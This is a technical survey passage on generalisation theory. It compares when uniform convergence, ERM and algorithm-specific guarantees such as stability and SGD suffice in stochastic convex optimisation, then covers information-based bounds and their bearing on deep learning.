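| Examples n | General condition | What holds for all convex Lipschitz losses on the unit ball | What a guarantee can rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10¹⁰ | n > d/ε² | Empirical risk is within ε of population risk at every parameter | The dimension alone |
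| 10⁸ to 10¹⁰ | d/ε + 1/ε² < n < d/ε² | Every ERM has excess risk at most ε | The fact that the output minimises F_S |
| 10⁴ to 10⁸ | 1/ε² < n < d/ε + 1/ε² | Some algorithms have excess risk at most ε, but an ERM may not | The choice of algorithm, or extra structure in the loss |
| Below 10⁴ | n < 1/ε² | No algorithm has excess risk at most ε on every problem | Extra structure in the loss |

Between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰ examples, an ERM has low excess risk, but the empirical risk of other parameters can be a poor estimate of their true risk. Suppose a firm accepts an empirical risk 0.2 above the minimum in exchange for a parameter that is cheaper to use. The bound for approximate ERMs guarantees only that this parameter's excess risk is at most about 0.4. With more than 10¹⁰ examples, uniform convergence lowers this limit to about 0.2.

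Between 10⁴ and 10⁸ examples, a stability argument is unnecessary if the loss is generalised linear, as in logistic regression. Uniform convergence already holds from about 10⁴ examples for these losses, so every ERM generalises. For general convex losses, a guarantee has to be proved for a specific algorithm, such as penalised ERM or one-pass SGD.

Assuming linear losses does not reduce the number of examples needed below 10⁴, because the losses in the biased-coin problem are already linear. With strongly convex losses and λ = 1, the excess risk of ERM falls in proportion to 1/n, so on the order of 100 examples are enough.

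With the proved constants, these boundaries are much less sharp. Feldman's constructions show that uniform convergence can fail with up to about 39 million examples and that a bad ERM can exist with up to about 3 million. The explicit bound of Carmon and colleagues guarantees an excess risk of at most 0.01 for every ERM only from about 140 billion examples, and the covering argument gives the same guarantee only from 2.4 trillion. The lowest boundary is better known, since one-pass SGD has expected excess risk of at most 0.01 with 10,000 examples, and the biased coin argument rules out success with probability 3/4 with fewer than 217.

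### Every learnable problem has a stable rule

Between 10⁴ and 10⁸, the proof for penalised ERM uses stability, unlike the proof for one-pass SGD. In 2010, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues asked how far stability accounts for learning in general. Their setting allows any set of parameters and any loss, convex or not, with values between −B and B.

They call a problem learnable if some rule has expected excess risk of at most r(n) for every distribution, where r(n) tends to 0. A rule asymptotically minimises the empirical risk if its expected empirical risk approaches the minimum of F_S, again at a rate that holds for every distribution. A rule A is stable in their sense if

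(1/n) · Σᵢ |f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾), z) − f(A(S), z)| ≤ γ(n)

for every sample, all replacements and every test example z, where γ(n) tends to 0. Uniform stability limits the effect of every position i. This condition is weaker, because a few positions may have a large effect as long as the average over all n positions is small.

They prove that a problem is learnable if and only if some stable rule asymptotically minimises the empirical risk. The "if" direction follows from the earlier bound of γ + α on expected excess risk, where α is the optimisation error.

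For the converse, we start with any rule A that learns the problem and define a new rule A′ that applies A to the first √n examples and ignores the rest.

- The excess risk of A′ is at most r(√n), since A′ is just A with a smaller sample.
- Replacing an ignored example has no effect, and replacing one of the other √n changes any loss by at most 2B. The average effect is therefore at most 2B/√n.
- The ignored examples are almost the whole sample, and they act as a test set. The expected absolute generalisation gap is therefore at most 3B/√n.

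It remains to show that A′ nearly minimises the empirical risk. Its empirical risk is close to its population risk, which is close to the smallest possible value F(w⋆). So we need to show that the minimum of F_S is not far below F(w⋆). This is true in the masked-norm example, even though ERM fails there, because the bad minimiser has empirical risk 0, which is also the smallest population risk. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that the same holds for every learnable problem.

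Their proof treats the sample as a distribution in its own right. Draw k examples from S at random with replacement, where k is much smaller than √n. For the distribution that gives each of the n examples probability 1/n, the population risk is F_S. Since A works for every distribution, its output on the k draws has an expected F_S within r(k) of the minimum. But the k draws contain a repeated example with probability at most k²/(2n). Without repeats they are also an ordinary sample from D, so the same output has expected population risk within r(k) of F(w⋆). The n − k examples left over are independent of this output, so its empirical and population risks are close. Together these steps give

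E|min F_S − F(w⋆)| ≤ 2r(k) + 2B/√n + 2Bk²/n.

With k = n^(1/4), the right-hand side tends to 0, which completes the proof.

The argument fails if A works only for some distributions. Let the parameters be the finite subsets of [0, 1], and let the loss be 0 if z belongs to the subset and 1 otherwise. For a continuous distribution, every finite subset has population risk 1, so every rule is optimal. Yet the set of sampled points has empirical risk 0, so the minimum of F_S is a useless estimate of the smallest population risk. It follows that no rule can learn this problem for all distributions.

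### What the construction costs

A′ needs far more data than A because it ignores most of its sample. If A has excess risk 1/√n, as one-pass SGD does, then A′ has excess risk n^(−1/4) and needs 10⁸ examples instead of 10⁴ to reach 0.01. With a million parameters, every ERM reaches 0.01 at about that sample size too. The guarantee that A′ fits the sample is weaker still. Its main term is 3r(n^(1/4)), or 3n^(−1/8), which is 0.3 at 10⁸ examples and falls below 0.01 only beyond 6·10¹⁹.

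A less extreme choice does better for convex problems. If A′ uses k examples, its excess risk is 1/√k and its instability is of order k/n. Both are of order n^(−1/3) when k = n^(2/3), or of order 0.01 with about a million examples. Penalised ERM does better still, because its instability and its optimisation error are both of order 1/√n. So stochastic convex optimisation always has a stable algorithm with the best possible rate, and we do not need the general construction to find it.

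The construction also shows that the theorem explains little about A itself. A′ is stable because it ignores some of the data, but it has low excess risk because A does, and the reason A does may have nothing to do with stability.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues obtain a stronger result by letting the output be random. The rule uses a random subset of √n examples instead of the first √n, which spreads the effect of replacing an example evenly over all positions. If A is stable in their averaged sense, the new rule is stable at every position. For convex losses, we can average the resulting parameters instead of choosing one at random, because the loss at the averaged parameters is at most the average of the individual losses.

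This leads to a universal learning method. It considers all rules for samples of size n and uses the one that minimises the sum of worst-case optimisation error and worst-case instability. For any learnable problem, its excess risk is at most 4r(√n) + 8B/√n. Nobody could run this method, because it requires searching over all functions from samples to distributions over parameters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues left finding a practical version as an open problem.

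### Successful rules that are not stable

The theorem guarantees that some stable rule exists, but a successful rule need not be stable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show this using the finite subsets again, but with the loss reversed so that it is 1 if z belongs to the subset and 0 otherwise. The empty set is now the best choice, with loss 0 on every example. Their rule returns the empty set if the sample contains a repeated value, and the sample itself otherwise.

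For a continuous distribution, repeats have probability 0, so the rule returns the sample. Its empirical risk is 1, the worst possible, while its population risk is 0, because a fresh example almost surely differs from every example in the sample. The rule is also as unstable as possible, since replacing zᵢ reduces the loss on zᵢ from 1 to 0.

The rule nevertheless learns the problem for every distribution. Suppose z is uniform over N values and n = 100. If N is also 100, a repeat is almost certain and the rule returns the empty set. If N is a million, there is probably no repeat, but the 100 returned values have a total probability of only 0.0001. In general, either the sample contains a repeat or its values have low total probability, so the excess risk is at most of order log(n/δ)/√n with probability 1 − δ.

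This rule is artificial, but one-pass SGD behaves the same way. For non-smooth losses and the usual step size of 1/√n, the stability bound of Bassily and colleagues is vacuous, but the regret argument still gives excess risk of order 1/√n. In the benign-underfitting example of Koren and colleagues, SGD is not even stable on average. They point out that the example also rules out uniform convergence over any smaller set of parameters containing SGD's output, even one chosen with the data, because the average loss on the sample is far from the expected loss at that output.

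The stability proof of Hardt and colleagues covers the same algorithm with the same step size when the loss is sufficiently smooth. So whether a stability argument is available for SGD depends on how smooth the loss is, but SGD's excess risk guarantee does not.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues show that, for every learnable problem, any two of the following properties imply the third: low excess risk, near-minimal empirical risk and a small generalisation gap. The table applies this result to rules for non-smooth convex losses, with each entry describing the worst case in high dimension.

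| Rule | Low excess risk | Near-minimal empirical risk | Small generalisation gap | Uniformly stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised ERM, λ = 1/√n | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SGD, n draws with replacement | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| One-pass SGD | Yes | No | No | No |
| An unlucky choice of ERM | No | Yes | No | No |
| A fixed parameter | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In the setting of the third row, the final training loss does not indicate how good the output is. The average of the losses that SGD incurs on each example before using it is a better guide, because each loss is measured at an iterate that does not yet depend on that example. By convexity, the expected value of this average is at least the expected population risk of the averaged output.

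### When success does imply stability

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that if a rule nearly minimises the empirical risk and learns the problem for every distribution, it must have average replace-one stability. Their general proof gives a slower rate for stability than for learning. For convex losses, facts from the analysis of SGD give a sharper result.

Suppose a rule A has expected excess risk ε and its expected empirical risk is within α of the minimum. By the regret inequality, the expected minimum of F_S lies between F(w⋆) − 1/√n and F(w⋆). Therefore

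−α ≤ E[F(A(S)) − F_S(A(S))] ≤ ε + 1/√n.

The quantity in the middle equals the average effect of replacing one example, so A is stable on average with γ = max{α, ε + 1/√n}.

An exact ERM has α = 0, so excess risk ε implies average stability of at most ε + 1/√n, and average stability γ implies excess risk of at most γ. In the range where some ERMs fail, proving that a particular ERM succeeds therefore means proving that it is stable on average, up to an error of 1/√n. The proof may rely on another property, such as the generalised linear form of the loss, but its conclusion still implies average stability. Low excess risk does not imply uniform stability, and SGD with replacement is a counterexample.

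### Bounds based on information

Another family of arguments limits how much the output reveals about the sample. The mutual information I(ŵ; S) measures how much knowing the output ŵ reduces uncertainty about S. It is 0 if the two are independent. Xu and Raginsky proved that for losses between −1 and 1,

E[F(ŵ) − F_S(ŵ)] ≤ √(2·I(ŵ; S)/n).

The dimension does not appear in this bound, so it might seem able to explain why some algorithms avoid the dependence on d.

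Suppose each example z is a vector of d random signs divided by √d, and the loss is ½‖w‖² − ⟨w, z⟩. The ERM is then the sample mean z̄. With n = 10,000 and d = 1,000,000, replacing one example moves z̄ by at most 0.0002, and the expected generalisation gap is 1/n = 0.0001. But each coordinate of z̄ reveals how many of the n signs in that coordinate are positive, which is about 5.3 nats of information (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The million coordinates together carry 5.3 million nats, so the information-based bound on the gap is about 33.

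Adding noise to the output or using a different algorithm does not fix this in general, as Livni (2023) proved in *Information Theoretic Lower Bounds for Information Theoretic Upper Bounds*. For every algorithm that reaches expected excess risk ε < 1/54 with n examples, there is a distribution for which the mutual information is at least of order d/(ε⁵n⁶), up to logarithmic factors. The proof uses a fingerprinting lemma from privacy research, by which an accurate estimate of a coin's unknown bias must be correlated with the tosses. An accurate output therefore carries a little information about each of the d coordinates, which adds up to the factor of d in the bound.

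For an algorithm with the optimal error of 1/√n, the information is at least of order d/n^(7/2), and the resulting bound on the gap is at least of order √d/n^(9/4). This lower limit exceeds 1/√n only when d is above n^(7/2), which is 10¹⁴ for n = 10,000. Livni obtains a stronger result for algorithms whose empirical risk is within order 1/n of the minimum. For these, the information bound is at best of order √(d/n), which is no better than uniform convergence for general Lipschitz losses.

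The hard problem in the proof has the squared distance ‖w − z‖² as its loss. Uniform convergence holds for this loss at a rate of 1/√n in every dimension, so the information bound fails on a problem that the older method solves easily.

### Conditional information and memorisation

Steinke and Zakynthinou proposed a measure, conditional mutual information (CMI), that has an upper bound that does not depend on d. In their setup, n pairs of examples are drawn, and a fair coin toss for each pair decides which of the two goes into the training sample. CMI is the information that the output carries about the coin tosses when all 2n examples are known. It is at most n bits because there are n tosses. For 1-Lipschitz convex losses on the unit ball, the expected generalisation gap is at most √(8·CMI/n), with CMI in nats. This bound is useful only if CMI is a small fraction of n.

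In the sample-mean example, one can tell almost perfectly from z̄ which examples the algorithm used. The inner product of z̄ with a fresh example is about 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√(nd) = 0.00001. For a training example it is higher by 1/n = 0.0001, which is ten standard deviations. The CMI is therefore close to n bits, and the bound it gives is about 2.4. Stability gives a good bound here because each example moves the output only slightly. These small movements are nearly perpendicular in high dimension, so each example can still be detected in the output, which makes the CMI large.

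Attias, Dziugaite and colleagues (2024), in *Information Complexity of Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved that the conditional mutual information (CMI) bound fails in this way for every accurate algorithm. For the linear loss −⟨w, z⟩ in dimension of order n²·log n or more, and for any algorithm that reaches excess risk ε with high probability, there is a distribution for which the CMI is at least of order 1/ε². The optimal sample size is also of order 1/ε², so at that size the CMI bound on the gap is a constant, although the excess risk is at most ε. For strongly convex losses, the lower bound on the CMI and the optimal sample size are both of order 1/ε, so the bound fails again.

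With more data the bound can become useful again. If an algorithm uses only about 1/ε² of its n examples, its CMI stays at that order however large n is, and the bound falls to ε once n is of order 1/ε⁴, or 10⁸ for ε = 0.01. The rule that gains stability by using only √n examples needs a sample of the same order. The lower bound also settles a question raised by Livni, by showing that no algorithm can have both excess risk of order 1/√n and CMI well below √n.

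Attias and colleagues also turn the lower bound into an attack. Their adversary sees the algorithm's output, the distribution and one example at a time, and must decide whether the example was in the training sample. For any algorithm with the optimal sample size, there is a distribution on which the adversary can identify a constant fraction of the training examples while rarely mistaking a fresh example for one of them. Arguments based on sample compression therefore fail too. They apply when a small subset of the sample determines the output, as the support vectors do for a support vector machine, but at the optimal sample size the subset would have to contain a constant fraction of the examples.

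### Attempts to repair the information bounds

A natural fix is to measure information in something less detailed than the output. Wang and Mao use only the difference between the losses on the two examples in each pair. These differences are enough because the generalisation gap is their average, with signs set by the coins.

Yueksel (2026), in *An Accuracy–Information Tradeoff for Loss-Difference Conditional Mutual Information*, shows that for every accurate algorithm at the optimal sample size, the loss differences still carry order n bits of information under some distribution. The resulting bound on the generalisation gap stays above a constant, even though uniform convergence limits the true gap to order 1/√n. The result covers a class of linear predictors that includes logistic regression with a quadratic penalty, and the dimension need only be proportional to n.

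The mismatch arises because the bound multiplies the information by the full range of the loss, which is of order 1, while the typical loss difference is of order ε. A tiny difference can reveal a coin as clearly as a large one. Yueksel shows that replacing the full range with the typical size gives a bound of the right order on average over the distributions considered. However, the typical size of the differences already bounds the gap without using the information.

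Sefidgaran, Nadjahi and Zaidi (2025), in *Tighter CMI-Based Generalization Bounds via Stochastic Projection and Quantization*, compress the output before measuring its information. They project it onto a random low-dimensional subspace, add noise, and account separately for the resulting change in the generalisation gap. On the linear problem of Attias and colleagues, projecting to one dimension gives a bound of 8/√n for 1-Lipschitz losses on the unit ball. The method also gives a bound of order 1/√n on Livni's problem. The earlier failures therefore apply to bounds that use the information in the raw output, not to all CMI bounds.

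The bound of 8/√n holds for every algorithm, and uniform convergence gives the same order for these losses, so the bound cannot explain why penalised ERM succeeds on problems where other ERMs fail. For any algorithm on the linear problem, Sefidgaran and colleagues also construct a compressed version that has nearly the same expected generalisation gap and does not memorise its data. This does not contradict the attack, because the compressed outputs can lie far outside the unit ball, and a similar gap does not imply a similar excess risk.

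## How far the results carry to other losses, norms and neural networks

Feldman's lower bounds for ERM use non-smooth losses, the Euclidean ball and distributions built to make ERM fail. He checked common changes to this setup and found that most do not remove the failure, although the choice of norm can change how much worse ERM is than the best algorithm.

### Smooth losses

The kinks in the loss g_V come from its maximum. Feldman removes them by using a sum of quadratic bumps,

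h_V(w) = Σ max(0, ⟨u, w⟩ − 7/8)², summed over all u in V.

Each bump is positive only on a small cap around its packing vector u. A point w in this cap satisfies ‖u − w‖² ≤ 2 − 2⟨u, w⟩ < 1/4, so it is less than 1/2 from u. The packing vectors are at least 1 apart, so at most one bump is positive at any point. The sum is therefore no steeper than a single bump, however many vectors V contains. The sum's gradient has length at most 1/4 and changes between two points by at most twice the distance between them.

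The loss at a packing vector u is (1/8)² = 1/64 if V contains u, and 0 otherwise. If a fair coin decides whether V contains each vector, every packing vector has population risk 1/128, while the origin has risk 0. As before, when n ≤ d/6, some packing vector is probably in none of the sampled sets V, so it has zero empirical risk and is an ERM with excess risk 1/128. If V instead includes each vector with probability 64ε, the excess risk is ε, and such an ERM probably exists for n up to d/(1024ε).

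Smoothness does help the best algorithm. For non-negative smooth losses, SGD has excess risk of order 1/n + √(F(w⋆)/n). Zhang, Yang and Jin (2017), in *Empirical Risk Minimization for Stochastic Convex Optimization*, prove a bound of order d/n + √(F(w⋆)/n) for ERM, up to logarithmic factors. In Feldman's smooth problem F(w⋆) = 0, so SGD needs on the order of 1/ε examples and ERM needs on the order of d/ε. For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.001, ignoring constants, SGD needs a thousand examples and ERM needs a billion. Without smoothness, the guarantee for SGD would require a million.

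### Losses that are quick to compute

Evaluating g_V directly means checking exponentially many inner products. Feldman's coded losses avoid this search by using the error-correcting code's decoder. The loss for index j exceeds its minimum of 1 − ρ/2 only if some codeword u, scaled to length 1, satisfies ⟨u, w⟩ > 1 − ρ/2, which implies ‖w − u‖² < ρ. Each coordinate where w and u differ in sign adds at least 1/d to this squared distance, so their signs differ in fewer than ρd coordinates.

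The code can correct that many errors, so applying the decoder to the signs of w recovers u and its message. The last step is to check whether the message has a 1 in position j. With Spielman's codes, the whole computation takes a number of steps proportional to d, so ERM can fail even when every loss can be evaluated quickly.

### An ℓ1 penalty does not help

The ℓ1 norm ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates of w. Statisticians often add a multiple of it to the empirical risk to get solutions with few non-zero coordinates. Unlike the squared-norm penalty, this penalty does not prevent ERM from failing.

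Feldman shows this by moving the hard problem to a region where the penalty is linear. Let c be the vector with every coordinate equal to 1/√d. For each packing vector u, the coordinates of u + c are all 0 or 2/√d. When no coordinate of w is negative, ‖w‖₁ is simply the sum of its coordinates. On the ball of radius 2, consider the loss

g_V(w − c) − λ·(w₁ + … + w_d), with 0 < λ ≤ 1/√d.

Adding the penalty λ‖w‖₁ leaves g_V(w − c) plus a nonnegative term that is zero at c and at every u + c. So if u is missing from the sample, u + c minimises the penalised empirical risk. The penalised population risk is 3/4 at u + c and 1/2 at c. Feldman states the result for the quadratic bumps, for which the difference between the two risks is 1/128.

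The same method cannot cancel a squared-norm penalty, because we would have to subtract (λ/2)‖w‖² from the loss. The result would not be convex, since it would curve downwards wherever g_V is flat.

### Bounded losses that are not Lipschitz

The Lipschitz condition limits how narrow a cap can be, and so how many separate caps fit around the ball. If we require only that losses lie between 0 and 1, ERM can fail at every sample size even in two dimensions.

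The construction uses m evenly spaced points on the unit circle. Each point u has a bump, a function of w that is 0 when ⟨u, w⟩ ≤ 1 − 2/m² and then rises linearly in ⟨u, w⟩ to 1 at w = u. A bump is positive only within 2/m of its point, and the points are at least 4/m apart, so the bumps do not overlap. The loss is the sum of the bumps for a random subset of the points, which includes each point independently with probability 1/2.

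For any n, let the number of points be m = 2ⁿ. With probability above 0.63, some point is missing from all n sampled sets, and that point is an ERM with an excess risk of 1/2. For n = 20, there are about a million points, and each bump has a slope of about 5.5·10¹¹. So no finite sample size guarantees a small excess risk for every ERM on all bounded convex losses. However, an algorithm by Rakhlin and Sridharan solves all such problems on a Euclidean ball with order 1/ε² examples, up to logarithmic factors.

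Limiting the curvature of the losses rules out this failure. Zhang and colleagues prove that ERM has excess risk of order √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, for non-negative smooth losses, without assuming a Lipschitz constant. A smooth version of Feldman's bumps would need curvature of order m⁴, so a fixed bound on curvature also limits the number of bumps.

### Other norms

So far, we have used Euclidean distance to define both the parameter set and the Lipschitz condition. We can use another norm for both, so that W is its unit ball and the losses at any two points of W differ by at most the distance between those points in that norm. Two common choices are the ℓ1 norm and the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute value of any coordinate, so its unit ball is the box in which every coordinate lies between −1 and 1.

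| Norm | Best algorithm | Every ERM | Uniform convergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | log d/ε² | d/ε + log d/ε² | d/ε² |
| Euclidean | 1/ε² | d/ε + 1/ε² | d/ε² |
| ℓ∞ | d/ε² | d/ε² | d/ε² |

The table omits constants throughout and logarithmic factors in the upper bounds for ERM. For d = 1,000,000 and ε = 0.01, the best algorithm needs about 140,000 examples in the ℓ1 setting, 10,000 in the Euclidean setting and 10 billion in the ℓ∞ setting.

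Feldman's construction works in every row after rescaling. For the ℓ1 norm, the loss uses vectors s with entries ±1, and the bad parameters are s/d. Each s still has inner product 1 with s/d and at most 1/2 with any other bad parameter, so the calculation does not change.

Carmon and colleagues showed that the upper bound for ERM extends to other norms, including ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The non-negative remainder in their proof contributes d/ε in every norm, while the contribution of the linear part depends on how accurately the sample estimates the average gradient. In the ℓ1 setting, it depends on the largest error in any coordinate, which is of order √(log d/n). In the ℓ∞ setting, it depends on the sum of the errors over all coordinates, which can reach order √(d/n).

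Cheng and colleagues show that, in the ℓ∞ setting, linear losses are already as hard as any others. Their problem hides a vector b of d signs. Each example picks a coordinate j at random and gives a coin toss that equals bⱼ with probability (1 + ρ)/2. The loss is −wⱼ times the toss, so

F(w) = −(ρ/d)·⟨b, w⟩.

This is smallest at w = b, where it equals −ρ. With ρ = 4ε, an excess risk of at most ε requires the average of bᵢwᵢ over the d coordinates to be at least 3/4, so an algorithm must learn most of the hidden signs bᵢ. Learning each sign takes on the order of 1/ρ² tosses, and each example provides a toss for only one coordinate, so the algorithm needs on the order of d/ε² examples.

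On the Euclidean ball the same losses are much easier to learn. The optimum is b/√d, and its population risk is ρ/√d below that of the origin. An accuracy of order ε corresponds to ρ of order ε√d, so the d/ρ² tosses needed to learn the signs come to only 1/ε². The dimension matters in the box because the parameter can be large in every coordinate at once.

### What changes without convexity

Cheng and colleagues also remove the convexity assumption. For general Lipschitz losses on the Euclidean ball, all three sample complexities are of order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². The upper bound follows from the same chaining argument as before, which does not use convexity. The lower bound comes from a construction in which the learner must find the only good parameter among exponentially many candidates.

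Each packing vector u is the centre of a well shaped like an upside-down cone, with radius and depth 1/4, and the wells do not overlap. Each example switches on a random subset of the wells, and the loss at a point in an active well is minus the well's depth at that point. One hidden well is active with probability (1 + ρ)/2, and every other well with probability (1 − ρ)/2. The population risk at the bottom of the hidden well is −(1 + ρ)/8, which is at least ρ/4 lower than at any point outside it.

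With ρ = 8ε, an algorithm with excess risk at most ε must return a point in the hidden well, which identifies the well. Identifying one of M wells takes about ln M nats of information, and each example provides at most order ρ² nats. Since ln M is proportional to d, the algorithm needs at least order d/ε² examples.

A convex function cannot have separate wells, because its value between two points never exceeds the larger of its values at those points. Feldman's convex losses have separate peaks, and an algorithm can avoid them all by always returning the origin, whereas no fixed output works in the problem with wells.

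Convexity reduces the sample size that the best algorithm needs from order d/ε² to 1/ε², and the sample size that ERM needs from d/ε² to d/ε + 1/ε². Uniform convergence still requires order d/ε² samples.

Even without convexity, the dimension d affects the sample complexity only through the number of parameter vectors that an algorithm may have to tell apart. If these vectors are the points with integer coordinates in a ball of radius 10 in a million dimensions, each has at most 100 non-zero coordinates. Cheng and colleagues show that the factor d in all three sample complexities then falls from a million to about a thousand.

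### Uniform convergence in deep learning

Neural networks often have far more weights than training examples. With d = 10⁹ and n = 10⁶, √(d/n) is about 32, so uniform convergence over all weights gives no useful bound. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that large networks can fit random labels. Many researchers then tried to prove uniform convergence only for the networks that training reaches, such as those whose weights stay close to their initial values.

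Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argued that this restriction might not be enough. They trained five-layer networks on images of handwritten digits, using SGD with one example per step. As n grew, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.43), but two leading bounds grew at least as fast as n^0.68. The bounds depend on the size of the weights and their distance from initialisation, which increased with n. The bounds scaled better with n when the batches were larger.

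The tightest possible version of uniform convergence discards an unlikely set of samples, with total probability at most δ, and keeps only the parameters that the algorithm outputs on the remaining samples. The bound is the largest gap between population risk and empirical risk for any of these parameters on any of the remaining samples.

Even this bound fails for a linear classifier. Each example has a label y = ±1 and an input with two parts. The first part is 2y·v, where v is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The second is Gaussian noise in D dimensions with variance 32/D in each coordinate. One gradient step from zero on the whole sample produces a classifier whose output on a fresh example is a signal of 4y plus noise with a standard deviation of about 32√(n/D). With D = 1,000n, the standard deviation is about 1, so the classifier misclassifies only about 4 in 100,000 fresh examples.

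The weights include each training example's noise vector, which adds about 32 in the direction of the correct label when the classifier is applied to that example. If we reverse the noise in every training example but keep the labels, this contribution becomes −32. The total is then about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every reversed example wrong.

The reversed sample has the same distribution as the original, so if we keep a set of samples with total probability at least 3/4, a random sample and its reversal are both in the set with probability at least 1/2. The classifier trained on the sample has population risk near 0 but empirical risk 1 on the reversal, so the uniform bound is close to 1.

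Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a two-layer network with 100,000 hidden units. Each data point lay on one of two concentric spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.1, and its label indicated which one. The network classified new points well. But when the researchers moved every training point to the other sphere and changed its label to match, the network misclassified all of them. They conjectured that SGD finds decision boundaries that are simple overall but have tiny irregularities around the training points.

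This result fixes both the algorithm and the distribution, whereas Feldman's concerns all parameters in a ball and a worst-case distribution. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that it therefore does not contradict the equivalence between learning and uniform convergence in binary classification, which concerns all distributions at once.

The argument applies only to two-sided bounds. In the linear example, the empirical risk on the reversed sample is much higher than the population risk, whereas in overfitting it is lower. If the loss is non-negative and every remaining classifier has population risk at most ε, then F(w) − F_S(w) is at most ε, so one-sided uniform convergence holds. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) also notes that no one-sided version of the result is possible. The one-sided bound does not explain why the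 population risk is low, because it assumes that it is. Nagarajan and Kolter also argue that the methods then in use effectively prove two-sided bounds. They leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes an explicit penalty.

### The defence by means of a surrogate

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, replied that uniform convergence can still be useful if we apply it to a different predictor. They compare the trained predictor ŵ with a surrogate Q, which may be random, and write the expected generalisation gap as

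E[F(ŵ) − F(Q)] + E[F(Q) − F_S(Q)] + E[F_S(Q) − F_S(ŵ)].

Uniform convergence needs to bound only the middle term. Other arguments can handle the differences between Q and ŵ.

They illustrate this with inputs that are random strings of bits. The classifier is wrong only on strings that are outside the sample but whose exact opposite, with every bit flipped, is in it. It is almost never wrong on new data, but it is wrong on nearly every example in the flipped sample, so uniform convergence fails as it does for the linear classifier.

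The surrogate randomly redraws the first k bits of each training input before applying the same rule. This leaves the expected population risk unchanged. The surrogate's error on the flipped sample falls to about 2⁻ᵏ, and uniform convergence holds for the surrogates once k is somewhat larger than log₂ n. For 100-bit inputs, n = 1,000 and k = 30, the resulting bound on the original classifier's expected generalisation gap is about 0.000013.

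Negrea and colleagues' other example is linear regression with more features than examples, where the algorithm returns the shortest parameter that fits the sample exactly. They prove that direct uniform convergence fails here. For large n, it cannot give a bound as low as 1.5 times the variance of the label noise, although under suitable conditions the true gap approaches the variance. Their surrogate is the parameter the algorithm would have returned if the labels had no noise. Uniform convergence holds for these surrogates, but the proof needs a separate argument, due to Bartlett and colleagues, for the effect of the noise.

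The two papers are therefore compatible. Nagarajan and Kolter show that uniform convergence alone cannot explain generalisation in their examples, while Negrea and colleagues show that it can be part of the explanation. In both of Negrea and colleagues' examples, choosing the surrogate requires knowing the structure of the problem. It is much less clear which surrogate to use for a network trained on photographs or text.

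### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Few researchers now expect uniform convergence over a fixed set of weights to explain why large networks generalise. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes such bounds as vacuous at practical scale. Nagarajan and Kolter proved that two-sided uniform bounds over a fixed set are vacuous in particular examples. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026) overstates their result by saying it covers every such uniform bound in deep learning. The survey turns instead to uniform bounds over sets of weights that depend on the data.

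Stability has not simply replaced uniform convergence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns that uniform stability may be too strong a requirement for large non-convex models. The usual stability proofs also need a Lipschitz constant that holds for all weights, which *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* describes as unavailable for non-convex losses. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) concludes that we should not expect any single classical mechanism to explain every case.

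PAC-Bayes bounds, another approach, apply to weights drawn at random from a distribution that can be chosen during training. The bounds get looser as this distribution gets further from a reference distribution. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) continues this work for deep networks. These bounds can be informative at practical scale, but *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* points out that this requires tuning the reference distribution along the path of training. The bound then depends on that path as well as on the final network.

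*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues that neural networks never required a new theory of generalisation, because decades-old frameworks explain several supposedly puzzling effects. It reproduces these effects, including good predictions from models that fit noisy data exactly, with simple linear models. This is compatible with the failure of uniform convergence over a fixed set, because the older theory also includes other kinds of bound.

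### What convex counterexamples show about networks

The convex theorems do not apply directly to neural networks, because a network's loss is not convex in its weights. The hard distributions are also constructed to make a method fail, unlike the data in most applications. But a convex counterexample can still refute a general explanation that would also apply to convex problems.

One explanation for why neural networks generalise is that most parameters that fit the training data do so, and the choice of algorithm hardly matters. Chiang and colleagues proposed a thought experiment to test this, in which one picks a random solution that fits the training data and checks how well it generalises. Burla and Livni use stochastic convex optimisation as a simple setting for the same question. They construct a problem in which every parameter that fits the sample closely enough generalises poorly,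 yet SGD succeeds. They stress that this shows only that such problems exist, not that they are typical. If most networks that fit their data well do generalise, the reason must therefore lie in the networks or the data.

The non-convex lower bound of Cheng and colleagues means that when n is well below d, no algorithm has low excess risk on all Lipschitz losses. No property of SGD alone can therefore guarantee low excess risk on all of them, so a theory of why networks generalise has to assume something more about the architecture or the data.

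One-pass SGD succeeds even on convex problems where uniform convergence fails, so a vacuous uniform bound for a neural network is not evidence that the network will perform badly on new data.
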